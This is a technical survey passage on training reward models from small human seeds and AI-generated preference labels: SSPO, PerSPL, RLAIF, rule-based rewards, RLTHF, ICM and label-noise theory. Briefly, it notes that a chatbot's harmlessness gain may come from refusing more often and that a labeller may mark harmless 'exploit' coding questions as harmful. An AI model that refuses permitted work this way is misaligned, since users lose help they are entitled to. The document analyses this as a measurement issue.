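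On the window-opening task, SURF needed 400 labelled comparisons to match a robot that learned from the true reward. PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500 in an earlier study. On the walking task, Park and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, and SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 and 100. Pseudo-labels and clip-cutting each helped on their own.

The teacher in these results was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes or disagreements and there was a single correct reward to learn. The method also requested labels for the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, which made each label more informative than a label for a random pair. The robot kept adding new behaviour to the unlabelled pool as it learned. A developer with 200 human judgements of chatbot responses has noisier labels and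 a less clearly defined goal.

### Labelling single responses

Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), a method by Lee and colleagues, can use single unlabelled responses, such as the question-and-answer data that developers collect for ordinary fine-tuning, instead of pairs. It treats a response as a winner if its reward exceeds a threshold δ, and as a loser otherwise.

SSPO trains the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. The reward of a response y to a prompt x is

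r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

Here π is the probability the chatbot assigns the response, |y| is its number of tokens, and β is a constant. A response has a high reward if the chatbot assigns high probability to its tokens on average.

To find δ, the method smooths the reward distributions of the winners and losers in the seed, then chooses the value that would misclassify the fewest of them. Training begins with the labelled pairs alone. The weight of the pool then grows until the labelled pairs count only in proportion to their number. With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single responses, the final weight of the labelled pairs is at least 2.9%.

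A theorem gives conditions under which such a threshold exists. Let μ<sub>w</sub> and μ<sub>l</sub> be the mean rewards of winners and losers, and suppose that extreme rewards are at least as rare as under normal distributions with standard deviations σ<sub>w</sub> and σ<sub>l</sub>. For a seed of n pairs, choose t₁ and t₂ so that μ<sub>l</sub> + t₁ = μ<sub>w</sub> − t₂. If

n × [exp(−t₁² / 2σ<sub>l</sub>²) + exp(−t₂² / 2σ<sub>w</sub>²)] ≤ α

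then, with probability at least 1 − α, the threshold δ = μ<sub>l</sub> + t₁ lies above the reward of every loser in the seed and below that of every winner.

With 200 pairs, α = 0.05 and equal standard deviations, this requires the means of the two groups to differ by about 8.5 standard deviations. A larger seed needs a larger gap, because the threshold must separate more responses without a mistake. Real rewards overlap much more, as Lee and colleagues show for the early stages of training. The theorem also covers only the responses in the seed, so it doesn't guarantee correct labels for the pool. A threshold can still be useful when the condition fails. If the means of two normal distributions were two standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them would label 84% of responses correctly.

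Lee and colleagues used 611 pairs from UltraFeedback as the seed and single responses from UltraChat, a collection of AI-written conversations, as the pool. They measured the share of prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained chatbot's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. With Mistral 7B, SSPO reached 26.7%. The best of the other methods reached 18.2% with the same seed and 19.1% with ten times as many pairs. With Llama3-8B and 611 pairs, SSPO scored 14.8% and the best method that used only the seed scored 14.4%. SSPO's advantage on Llama became clear only with 6,113 pairs, when it scored 20.7% and the best alternative scored 16.7%.

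It is unclear how much of the gain on Mistral comes from the pseudo-labels. The pool consists of well-written responses, and raising the probability of such responses could improve a chatbot even if the labels were poor. In one example from the paper, the chatbot's instructions for sewing on a button follow the format of a similar UltraChat answer, with a list of materials and numbered steps. The main comparison doesn't include a chatbot trained further on all the UltraChat responses as good examples.

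The task in a toy experiment was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest. With ten labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSPO was 84.1% accurate, compared with 76.2% for the best method trained only on the labelled pairs. When Lee and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in half of the labelled pairs, SSPO still reached 75.7%. Labels that are wrong half of the time contain no information about which word is better, so this accuracy must have had another source, such as the initial language model, the unlabelled examples or the choice of settings.

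### Making scores comparable across prompts

A single threshold for all prompts can also fail because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences. A reward model can score the responses to one prompt at 101 and 100 and those to another at 1 and 0, and still rank both pairs correctly. Any threshold between 1 and 100 would then label both responses to the first prompt as winners and both responses to the second as losers.

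Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, address this by adding a penalty to the loss, the average over the labelled pairs of

((r(a) + r(b)) / 2)²

The penalty pushes the midpoint of each pair towards zero. In the example, both pairs would move to 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero would label all four responses correctly.

PerSPL trains personalised reward models, which predict the preferences of individual users. All users share one pool of single responses. For each user, the method fits a non-decreasing curve to that user's labelled pairs, counting winners as 1 and losers as 0. The curve converts a response's score into the probability that the user would have preferred it. The method keeps a response from the pool as good if this probability is above a threshold and as bad if it is below one minus that threshold, so the same response can be good for one user and bad for another.

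A small part of the reward model restarts from random weights at every round, so that it doesn't inherit the previous model's weights along with its pseudo-labels. This part takes its input from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that stays unchanged.

The experiments covered two datasets with real users and two with simulated ones. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons for users whose labels were used in the main training. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated, and each gives different weights to human ratings of qualities such as correctness. The Reddit data contain real people's choices between summaries.

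| Dataset and labelled pairs per user | Labels only | Labels and pool | Labels, pool and midpoint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 50, similar users | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
| HelpSteer2, 50, more varied users | 65.4% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Reddit, 100 | 69.5% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit, 150 | 69.0% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

Adding the pool lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points when both models used the penalty. For new users, who supplied 10 or 50 pairs each, the gain was 0.0 to 0.6 points. The penalty alone made almost no difference, so its main effect was to stop the pseudo-labels from lowering accuracy.

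The confidence threshold mattered surprisingly little. On HelpSteer2 with more varied users, accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, even though 0.5 filters out almost nothing. This differs from He and colleagues' argument that training on all predictions gains nothing. Here the pool contains single responses, and each user's curve uses human labels to reinterpret the scores, so the pseudo-labels can differ from the reward model's own predictions.

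The source of the unlabelled pool's responses mattered more. In a test with simulated users and 20% of the labels deliberately flipped, the pool added 3.2 points when its responses came from the same six language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 points when they all came from two other models.

### Seeds of a few hundred pairs

The RewardBench results provide little evidence about self-training from a seed of 200 labelled pairs. He et al. themselves warn that a model trained on too few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels and pass its errors on to later rounds.

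The most direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who reran SSRM with small seeds. The table compares SSRM with DPO and SimPO, which train on the seed alone. SimPO uses the same reward as SSPO. Each score is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the chatbot's answer, adjusted for answer length.

| Seed | Base model | DPO, seed-only | SimPO, seed-only | SSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
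| Business, 125 pairs | Mistral | 15.0% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| Business, 125 pairs | Llama | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| UltraFeedback, 611 pairs | Mistral | 17.0% | 13.2% | 14.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 611 pairs | Llama | 12.1% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Medicine, 1,093 pairs | Mistral | 8.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Medicine, 1,093 pairs | Llama | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

SSRM beat the better of these two seed-only methods in all three comparisons on Llama, by at most 1.1 points, but in none on Mistral. With 10,935 medical pairs, it led by 1.9 points on Mistral and 2.4 on Llama. Small seeds thus produced far less than the 15-point gain on RewardBench, but the two tests measure different things, since here an AI judge scores the finished chatbot.

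Lee and colleagues report that, with 125 business pairs, SSPO outperformed every alternative on the Llama model. The best alternative scored 3.6%, which means the chatbot still lost on almost every prompt.

The Chatbot Arena experiment by Xu and colleagues is the closest match to the developer's situation among tests on real human preferences. They used 25 labelled pairs from each of 19 people, 475 in total, to predict which chatbot answers those people would prefer. The unmodified Skywork model was already 80.3% accurate. LoRe, a personalised method with the same reward model design but no unlabelled pool, reached 81.3%, and PerSPL, which uses the pool, reached 83.0%. PerSPL's training also differed from LoRe's in other ways, so the pool may account for only part of the 1.7-point difference.

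An existing reward model therefore supplied most of the accuracy in that experiment. A developer with 200 pairs can test such a model on them before training anything. If the model's accuracy is about 80%, a test on 200 pairs measures it only to within 5.5 points either way. A gain of one or two points from self-training, typical with small seeds, would be too small to detect reliably even if the developer used every labelled pair for testing.

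## AI-generated preference labels for reward models

A reward model can learn from a separate AI labeller instead of from its own predictions. The labeller compares two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that each is better, and developers train the reward model on these probabilities. When they then use the reward model to train a chatbot, researchers call the process reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with an AI model's estimate. The result depends on how close the estimate is to human judgement and how its bias affects the models trained on it.

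### From a comparison to a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) used Google's PaLM 2 models as labellers. The labeller's input contains instructions or a principle, sometimes a few worked examples, the user's prompt, and two responses numbered 1 and 2. It ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The developer takes the probabilities the labeller assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1.

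The order of the responses can influence the labeller, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison once in each order and averaged the results. Suppose the labeller assigns a probability of 0.8 to response a being better when a comes first, but only 0.4 when a comes second. The labeller favours whichever response comes first, and the average of 0.6 records only a slight preference for a.

The reward model learns from this soft label with the same loss as the probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but its probability comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. For a label of 0.6, the loss is smallest when a scores 0.41 points higher than b.

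*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way to handle response order that takes less compute, which is to randomise the order within each pair. This stops the labeller from favouring the same response position throughout the dataset, but each label still depends partly on the order in which that pair was shown.

Lee and colleagues tested how the instructions affect agreement with human labels. For "reasoning", the labeller first wrote an explanation and then chose.

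| Instructions | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |

Most of the differences are one or two points, too small for the developer to detect with 200 preference pairs. The labeller's size mattered more. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the large PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for the small one and 62.7% for the smallest.

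Lee and colleagues picked examples by hand to cover a range of topics, but the examples helped only on harmlessness. Skywork's developers instead retrieved the human-labelled pairs most similar to the pair being labelled, showed them to several labellers, and combined the labellers' verdicts. A developer could retrieve examples from the human-labelled seed set in the same way.

### Constitutional AI

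Researchers at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI, a two-stage method for training a chatbot with a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model criticises and revises its own responses using the principles, and the developers fine-tune it on the revisions. In the second, an AI model picks the better response in each pair according to a principle, and the developers train a preference model on its choices.

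People compared responses for helpfulness, the AI model compared them for harmlessness, and one preference model was trained on both kinds of label. This split is practical because a short text can state much of what counts as harmful, and because people don't have to read thousands of harmful responses. Anthropic later reused the idea of a written constitution for its Constitutional Classifiers.

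The resulting chatbot did better than one trained only on example responses (supervised fine-tuning). But as Lee and colleagues point out, the experiment did not compare human labels with AI labels for the same task.

### Human labels against AI labels

Lee and colleagues made that comparison on three tasks. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels from a public dataset and another on AI labels for the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, and asked people to judge the results.

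| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the fine-tuned model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful responses preferred to those of the fine-tuned model | 64% | 63% |
| Responses judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences for summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people chose the chatbot trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. On harmlessness, that chatbot scored clearly higher than the other, and the fine-tuned model scored only 64%.

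The lead is surprising because the AI labeller agreed with the human harmlessness labels only about 72% of the time. If the human labels had all been right, a reward model trained on the AI labels should have done worse. But many of the human labels were probably close to arbitrary, since Lee and colleagues found that many responses were equally safe and hard to rank. The lead could also come from the chatbot refusing more often, which can raise its harmless rate because that measure ignores helpfulness.

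The human labels in these experiments came from full datasets, with roughly 30,000 to 40,000 pairs for each dialogue task. A developer with 200 pairs has a much weaker baseline and so more to gain from AI labels. However, a general-purpose model has already learned what a good summary is, and it may apply a new company rule less accurately.

Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. They also found that combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

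Even the smallest labeller was useful. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on its labels to those of the fine-tuned model 68% of the time, although it had agreed with human labels in only 62.7% of pairs. Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and had the same small labeller score every response from 1 to 10 during training. With P(i) as the probability of each score, the reward is the average

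score = Σ i × P(i)

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. People preferred summaries from this version to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from responses the chatbot wrote before training, so its scores become less reliable as the chatbot changes. A developer who drops the reward model must instead run the labeller on every response during training.

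### Rule-based rewards

Asking which of two responses is better leaves the labeller to weigh all the considerations at once. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, divide the judgement into simple statements about a single response, such as "refuses the request" or "lectures the user". An AI grader gives the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

R = r<sub>help</sub> + Σ w<sub>i</sub> × p<sub>i</sub>

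where r<sub>help</sub> is the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, p<sub>i</sub> is the grader's probability for statement i, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that statement.

People label a small set of responses, statement by statement, and the developers adjust the grader's instructions until its labels match the human labels. A small set of ranked responses is enough to fit the weights because there are only a few of them.

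Suppose a user asks for a working exploit, and the developer wants a brief refusal without a lecture. The weights are 2 for refusing, −1.5 for lecturing and −4 for giving working code.

| Response | P(refuses) | P(lectures) | P(working code) | Helpfulness score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
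| Working exploit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.0 | −0.6 |

The helpfulness model alone would rank the exploit first. The method also makes mistakes easier to find, because developers can trace a wrong total to a particular statement or weight. However, it can reward only the qualities that someone thought to write down. More recent work grades responses against longer lists of criteria, called rubrics. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers.

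### Sending difficult pairs to people

Lee and colleagues gained nothing from combining human and AI labels, but which pairs people label makes a large difference. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, send people the pairs that the AI labeller has probably got wrong. The method has five steps:

1. Have a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o label every pair.
2. Train a reward model on these labels.
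3. Rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the response that GPT-4o chose. At the bottom are pairs on which the reward model contradicts the label it was trained on.
4. Reverse the labels at the very bottom, and have people label the pairs just above them.
5. Train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels from the upper part of the ranking. Then return to step 3.

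The method works because a reward model mostly learns the regular patterns in its training labels, so a label that breaks the pattern is suspicious. But if GPT-4o consistently makes the same mistake, the reward model learns it too, and the mislabelled pairs rank near the top. Xu and colleagues therefore have people check a sample of top-ranked pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first round. This is enough to discover that the labeller has misunderstood the task, but not to find a moderate bias.

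On HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices between chatbot responses, accuracy was 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels, and the method raised it to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the method raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. Compared with labeling randomly chosen pairs, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR.

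Xu and colleagues also trained chatbots on the different sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred each chatbot's responses to those from before this training.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and people, random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and people, selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

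Adding selected human labels to the AI labels improved results by 8.9 points on HH-RLHF and 3.1 on TL;DR. The mixture also outperformed human labels for every pair, by 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and 2.1 on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues attribute this advantage to discarding the part of the ranking where noisy human labels tend to lie.

In a test on HH-RLHF, five rounds without any human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to only 75.7%. Adding human labels brought it to only 75.8%. Accuracy reached 87.7% when the method also repeated the human labels to give them more weight and discarded doubtful AI labels.

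Labelling six per cent of the developer's 100,000 comparisons would still require 6,000 human labels, 30 times as many as in the seed set. At the expert rates quoted earlier, these would cost between $60,000 and $180,000.

A developer with very few labels can instead use them to estimate how reliable the AI labels are overall. In *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) had a language model sort texts into a positive and a negative group, then used 50 human labels to estimate what share of each group was actually positive. They trained a classifier with a loss that corrects for these shares, used it to relabel all the texts, and repeated the process. When the task was to judge whether a response was safe or dangerous, accuracy rose over the rounds, while a classifier trained on the AI labels in the ordinary way had trouble learning the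 task at all. They tested only yes-or-no classification, so it is unclear how well the method would work on preference pairs. The correction also assumes that the mislabelled texts in each group are typical of their true class, which would be false if the language model mostly misjudged long responses.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The labeller in most of these experiments is at least as capable as the student. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied the opposite case, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained strong models on the labels of much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their measure of success was

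gap recovered = (student − weak labeller) / (strong model with correct labels − weak labeller)

If the weak labeller is 60% accurate, a strong model trained on correct labels is 80% accurate, and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

A student can outperform its labeller if it already knows the relevant concept from pretraining, because the labels then only have to indicate which concept to use. Students often outperformed their labellers on standard language tasks, but in reward modelling they stayed much closer to their labellers' level.

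A probable reason is that "better response", unlike the correctness of a sum, has no single definition. Human preferences combine accuracy, tone, length and caution in proportions that depend on the annotators. If a weak labeller gives too much weight to length, its labels reflect a slightly different preference that is just as easy to learn, and a strong student can learn that preference instead of the human one.

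### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the labeller's supervision too. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. It gives a set of labels the score

U = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

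where α is a constant. For preference pairs, a contradiction means that the labels rank a above b in one place and b above a in another. The search has four steps:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Choose another example and have the model label it, with the examples labelled so far in its prompt.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
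4. Keep the new label if U rises. If U falls, keep it only some of the time, and less often as the search continues.

The search can return to an example and change its label, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when Wen and colleagues began with eight wrong labels on a test of truthfulness, accuracy fell only moderately. Starting with correct labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting with random ones, with slightly less variation between runs. The developer's seed would therefore be a good starting point, but it would not improve the result by much.

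The next table shows what the score rewards, using invented probabilities for four comparisons.

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|
| All favour the more accurate response | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 |
| Three favour the more accurate response, one does not | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | −3.37 |
| All favour the longer response | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 |

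The score penalises the inconsistent set heavily, but it cannot distinguish accuracy from length if the model finds both equally easy to recognise.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses from Alpaca, a public dataset. Accuracy was 68.0% with ICM's labels, 65.5% with human labels and 65.2% with GPT-4o's labels. Each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. With 933 test pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 3 points, so ICM's lead over human labels is modest, though ICM had no human labels to learn from.

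Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to label 5,000 pairs for a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then trained a chatbot with that reward model. On average, this chatbot matched one trained with a reward model that had learned from Anthropic's high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding, where they suspect that the human labels were better.

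### Preferences that coherence cannot recover

ICM can recover only preferences that are salient to the pretrained model, meaning that the model readily connects them with the task description. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the word "sun". The instructions asked only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A company's preferred tone, or an unwritten exception to its rules, would be equally hard to recover.

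*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. A few human labels are consistent with many rules, and a large model can fit almost any of them. Maximising coherence selects the rule with the shortest description given what the pretrained model has learned. This works well for common concepts but misses a private liking for the sun, which has a long description. Combining coherence with human labels is therefore a form of semi-supervised learning whose assumptions come from the pretrained model.

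Other work found that ICM's elaborate search may be unnecessary. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) compared ICM with simpler methods. One of these starts with random labels, puts some labelled examples in the model's prompt, has the model relabel the data, and repeats. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) reports that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce.

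Canavan and colleagues then tested this method and several kinds of probe on harder data. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Less noticeable irrelevant features had smaller effects. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

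Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on maths problems. Confidence would therefore be a poor way to identify preference pairs that people disagree about.

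Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on the labels and these experiments did not, so ICM itself might have done somewhat better. But a developer without human labels could not notice such a failure. Even a small seed of human labels can reveal it, since labels that follow the wrong feature will often disagree with the human ones.

### Biases of AI labellers

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines a labeller as biased whenever its probability of preferring a response differs from the human probability, even if both favour the same response. If 60% of people prefer response a and the labeller gives it a probability of 95%, both choose a, so measuring agreement would miss the bias. But the reward model will learn a score difference of 2.94 points instead of 0.41, and a chatbot trained with it will pursue a slight preference far too strongly.

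Order bias is the easiest bias to measure, because the developer can reverse each pair and count how often the preferred response changes. Lee and colleagues found that it was worse in smaller labelling models, which may partly explain why those models had low agreement with people. Averaging over both orders reduces order bias but not other biases.

Length affects both human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues found that chatbots trained on either kind wrote longer responses than the fine-tuned model, which may have influenced the human judges. Both still did better than the fine-tuned model after the researchers corrected for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the same correction. A developer can use the seed to compare how often the labeller and the human annotators choose the longer response. If people choose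 it in 60% of pairs and the labeller in 75%, the labeller probably gives length too much weight.

A labeller may also favour responses written in its own style. To check, the developer can take seed pairs in which the labeller or a related model wrote one of the responses, and compare how often the labeller chooses that response with how often people do. Reversing the order of the responses does not help, because the style stays the same in either position.

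A similar bias can distort the evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models can favour students trained on data from a related model, whether the judge and the data generator are the same model, one derives from the other, or both belong to the same family. The paper also found this bias harder to detect than those already known. A developer who trains a chatbot on GPT-4o's labels and has GPT-4o judge the result may therefore see an improvement that people would not. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by using GPT-4o as the labeller and Claude as the judge.

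The risk is harder to rule out in the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both chatbots, but only one of them had learned from labels that a Claude model produced, which could have raised its scores. The reward model could equally have given the other chatbot higher scores if it had been trained on data similar to Anthropic's human labels.

### Consistent labels and correct labels

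One argument for AI labels is that crowd workers are inconsistent. On one of the summary datasets that Lee and colleagues used, human annotators agreed with each other on only 73% to 77% of pairs, while the best AI labeller agreed with them on 78%. This comparison favours the AI labeller, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the annotators had been confident. The results on Alpaca and on harmlessness are stronger evidence, because in both, people judged which labels had produced the better model.

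Wen and colleagues also found that a model learned more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels with random mistakes. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. This helped on their tests, where that understanding was mostly right, but a model would presumably learn the mistakes just as easily on tasks it understands wrongly.

Agreement between AI labellers is weak evidence that their labels are correct. Skywork's developers combine several models to limit any one model's bias, but this does not remove a bias that all the models share. Filters that compare several reward models have the same limitation. People can share biases too, but when the aim is to predict human preferences, a preference that most people hold is part of what the reward model should predict.

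The evidence favours AI labels over single crowd labels for general helpfulness and harmlessness, which are well covered in language models' training. The evidence is much weaker for company rules and specialist subjects. In medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues themselves regard labels from trained human experts as the standard to follow.

The developer can investigate the disagreements by having three more people judge each disputed pair without seeing either label. If most of them agree with the labeller, the original human label was probably a mistake. If most agree with the original label, the labeller is probably biased, especially if the pairs where this happens have something in common. If the labeller disagrees with the seed on 50 of the 200 pairs, this check takes 150 judgements, or about 12 to 25 hours of expert time. The developer should also include some pairs on which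 the labeller and the seed agree, because both labels may be wrong.

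## How labelling errors reach the trained model

If a labeller mislabels 10% of the pool, the student trained on those labels can repeat almost none of the mistakes or nearly all of them, depending mostly on whether the errors are random or systematic.

### Random errors

Suppose that every label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the prompt says and whichever other labels are wrong. A classifier then disagrees with a label in two cases: the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or the classifier is right and the label is wrong. If R is the classifier's true error rate, its rate of disagreement with the labels is

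(1 − η) × R + η × (1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η) × R

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed this model of label noise in 1988, and Diochnos (2026) surveys its consequences in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. As long as η is below one half, a classifier with a lower true error rate also disagrees less often with the noisy labels, so the noise doesn't change which classifier is best.

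Random labelling errors make it harder to tell which classifier is better. If a fraction η = 0.2 of the labels are flipped at random, two classifiers with true error rates of 10% and 15% disagree with the labels 26% and 29% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3, but the chance variation in each measurement does not shrink. That variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many labels to see the difference equally clearly. In general, n noisy labels are roughly as informative as n(1 − 2η)² correct ones.

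| Share of labels wrong at random | Correct labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 810 |
| 10% | 640 |
| 20% | 360 |
| 30% | 160 |
| 40% | 40 |

The same factor appears in Angluin and Laird's theorem. If a developer picks the classifier that disagrees least with m noisy labels, its true error rate is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²)

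where N is the number of candidate classifiers. For 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,100 labels when errors are very rare and 5,900 when 20% are wrong. The theorem assumes that one candidate makes no mistakes at all and that the developer knows an upper limit for η, which then takes its place in the formula. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that no method can avoid the factor. Its proof covers learners that use quantum data, and ordinary learners can't do better than those.

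The formula is only a guide for neural networks, because fine-tuning does not search through a list of candidates and a network can memorise wrong labels if it trains for too long. But classifiers often tolerate random errors in practice. In *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), three standard classifiers still performed well with 30% of the labels wrong, when both classes were equally common.

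Random errors also compress the scores. If a prompt has a probability p of being harmful, a model trained on the noisy labels learns η + (1 − 2η)p instead. With η = 0.2, its scores run from 0.2 to 0.8. A decision threshold of 0.5 still flags the same prompts, but a threshold of 0.1 would flag every prompt, and the developer would have to raise it to 0.26. In a reward model, a pair on which 90% of people agree should have a score difference of 2.2 points. The noisy labels reduce this to about 1.05, though the better response still scores higher.

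### Systematic errors

Real labellers make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. If the probability of a wrong label varies but stays below one half for every prompt, a classifier without errors still disagrees least with the labels. But among imperfect classifiers, one that makes more mistakes can disagree less with the labels than one that makes fewer. Suppose that 40% of the labels on vague prompts are wrong and none of those on clear prompts. Classifier A makes mistakes on 10% of all prompts, all of them vague, and classifier B on 5%, all of them clear. Compared with a classifier without errors, A disagrees with the labels on 2 percentage points more of the prompts and B on 5, so A matches the labels better although it makes twice as many mistakes.

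When the labeller mislabels more than half of the prompts of one kind, adding more of its labels for them makes the student more certain of the wrong answer. For example, if the labeller marks every harmless programming question containing "exploit" as harmful, and such questions make up 4% of traffic, a student that learns the labels perfectly will be wrong on that 4%.

*Label Noise* (2024) proves a lower bound that separates the two effects. For two classes, and labels that follow a fixed but partly wrong rule, no learning method can guarantee an error below

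s/2 + (a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n)

where s is the share of examples on which the labels carry too little information about the right class. The learner can only guess on those examples, and half of its guesses will be wrong. If s is 10%, the floor is 5%, however large n becomes.

Very few errors can defeat any method if they all fall on the same kind of example. Diochnos presents a proof of this by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, in which an adversary can replace some of the training examples. Suppose two possible rules differ on only one kind of prompt, which makes up 5% of traffic. Out of every 1,000 training examples, the adversary replaces 48 with prompts of this kind that carry the wrong label. The other 952 contain about 48 such prompts with the right label. Both labels then appear equally often on these prompts, so no method can determine which rule is correct, even with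 unlimited data. If the labels were instead flipped at random, the learner could tolerate any error rate below 50%. Even without an adversary, a labeller that consistently misreads one kind of prompt does similar damage.

### 200 human labels or 50,000 AI labels

To compare the developer's seed with a large set of AI labels, suppose that training on n correct labels gives an error rate 2/√n above the best possible. The constant 2 is invented, but it is plausible that the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the WildGuard experiments, the gap in F1 to full labelling fell from 0.122 with 200 labels to 0.042 with 2,000. That is a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 that the formula predicts.

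The 200 human labels then give an excess error of 14.1%. If 10% of the 50,000 AI labels are wrong at random, they are worth as much as 32,000 correct ones and give an excess error of 1.1%. If the same 10% are wrong systematically, the student learns the mistakes, and its excess error is about 10% + 0.9% = 10.9%. Ten times as many AI labels would reduce this only to 10.3%.

The AI labels break even with the human ones when their systematic errors affect 13.2% of prompts. A larger seed lowers this limit quickly:

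| Correct human labels | Excess error | Systematic error at which 50,000 AI labels break even |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.1% | 13.2% |
| 500 | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 2,000 | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 5,000 | 2.8% | 1.9% |

A more accurate labeller can produce a worse student if more of its errors are systematic. Suppose one labeller is wrong on 15% of prompts, 10 points at random and 5 systematically. Its student would have an excess error of about 6%. Another labeller might be wrong on only 14%, all systematically, and its student would have an excess error of 14.9%, which is worse than training on the seed.

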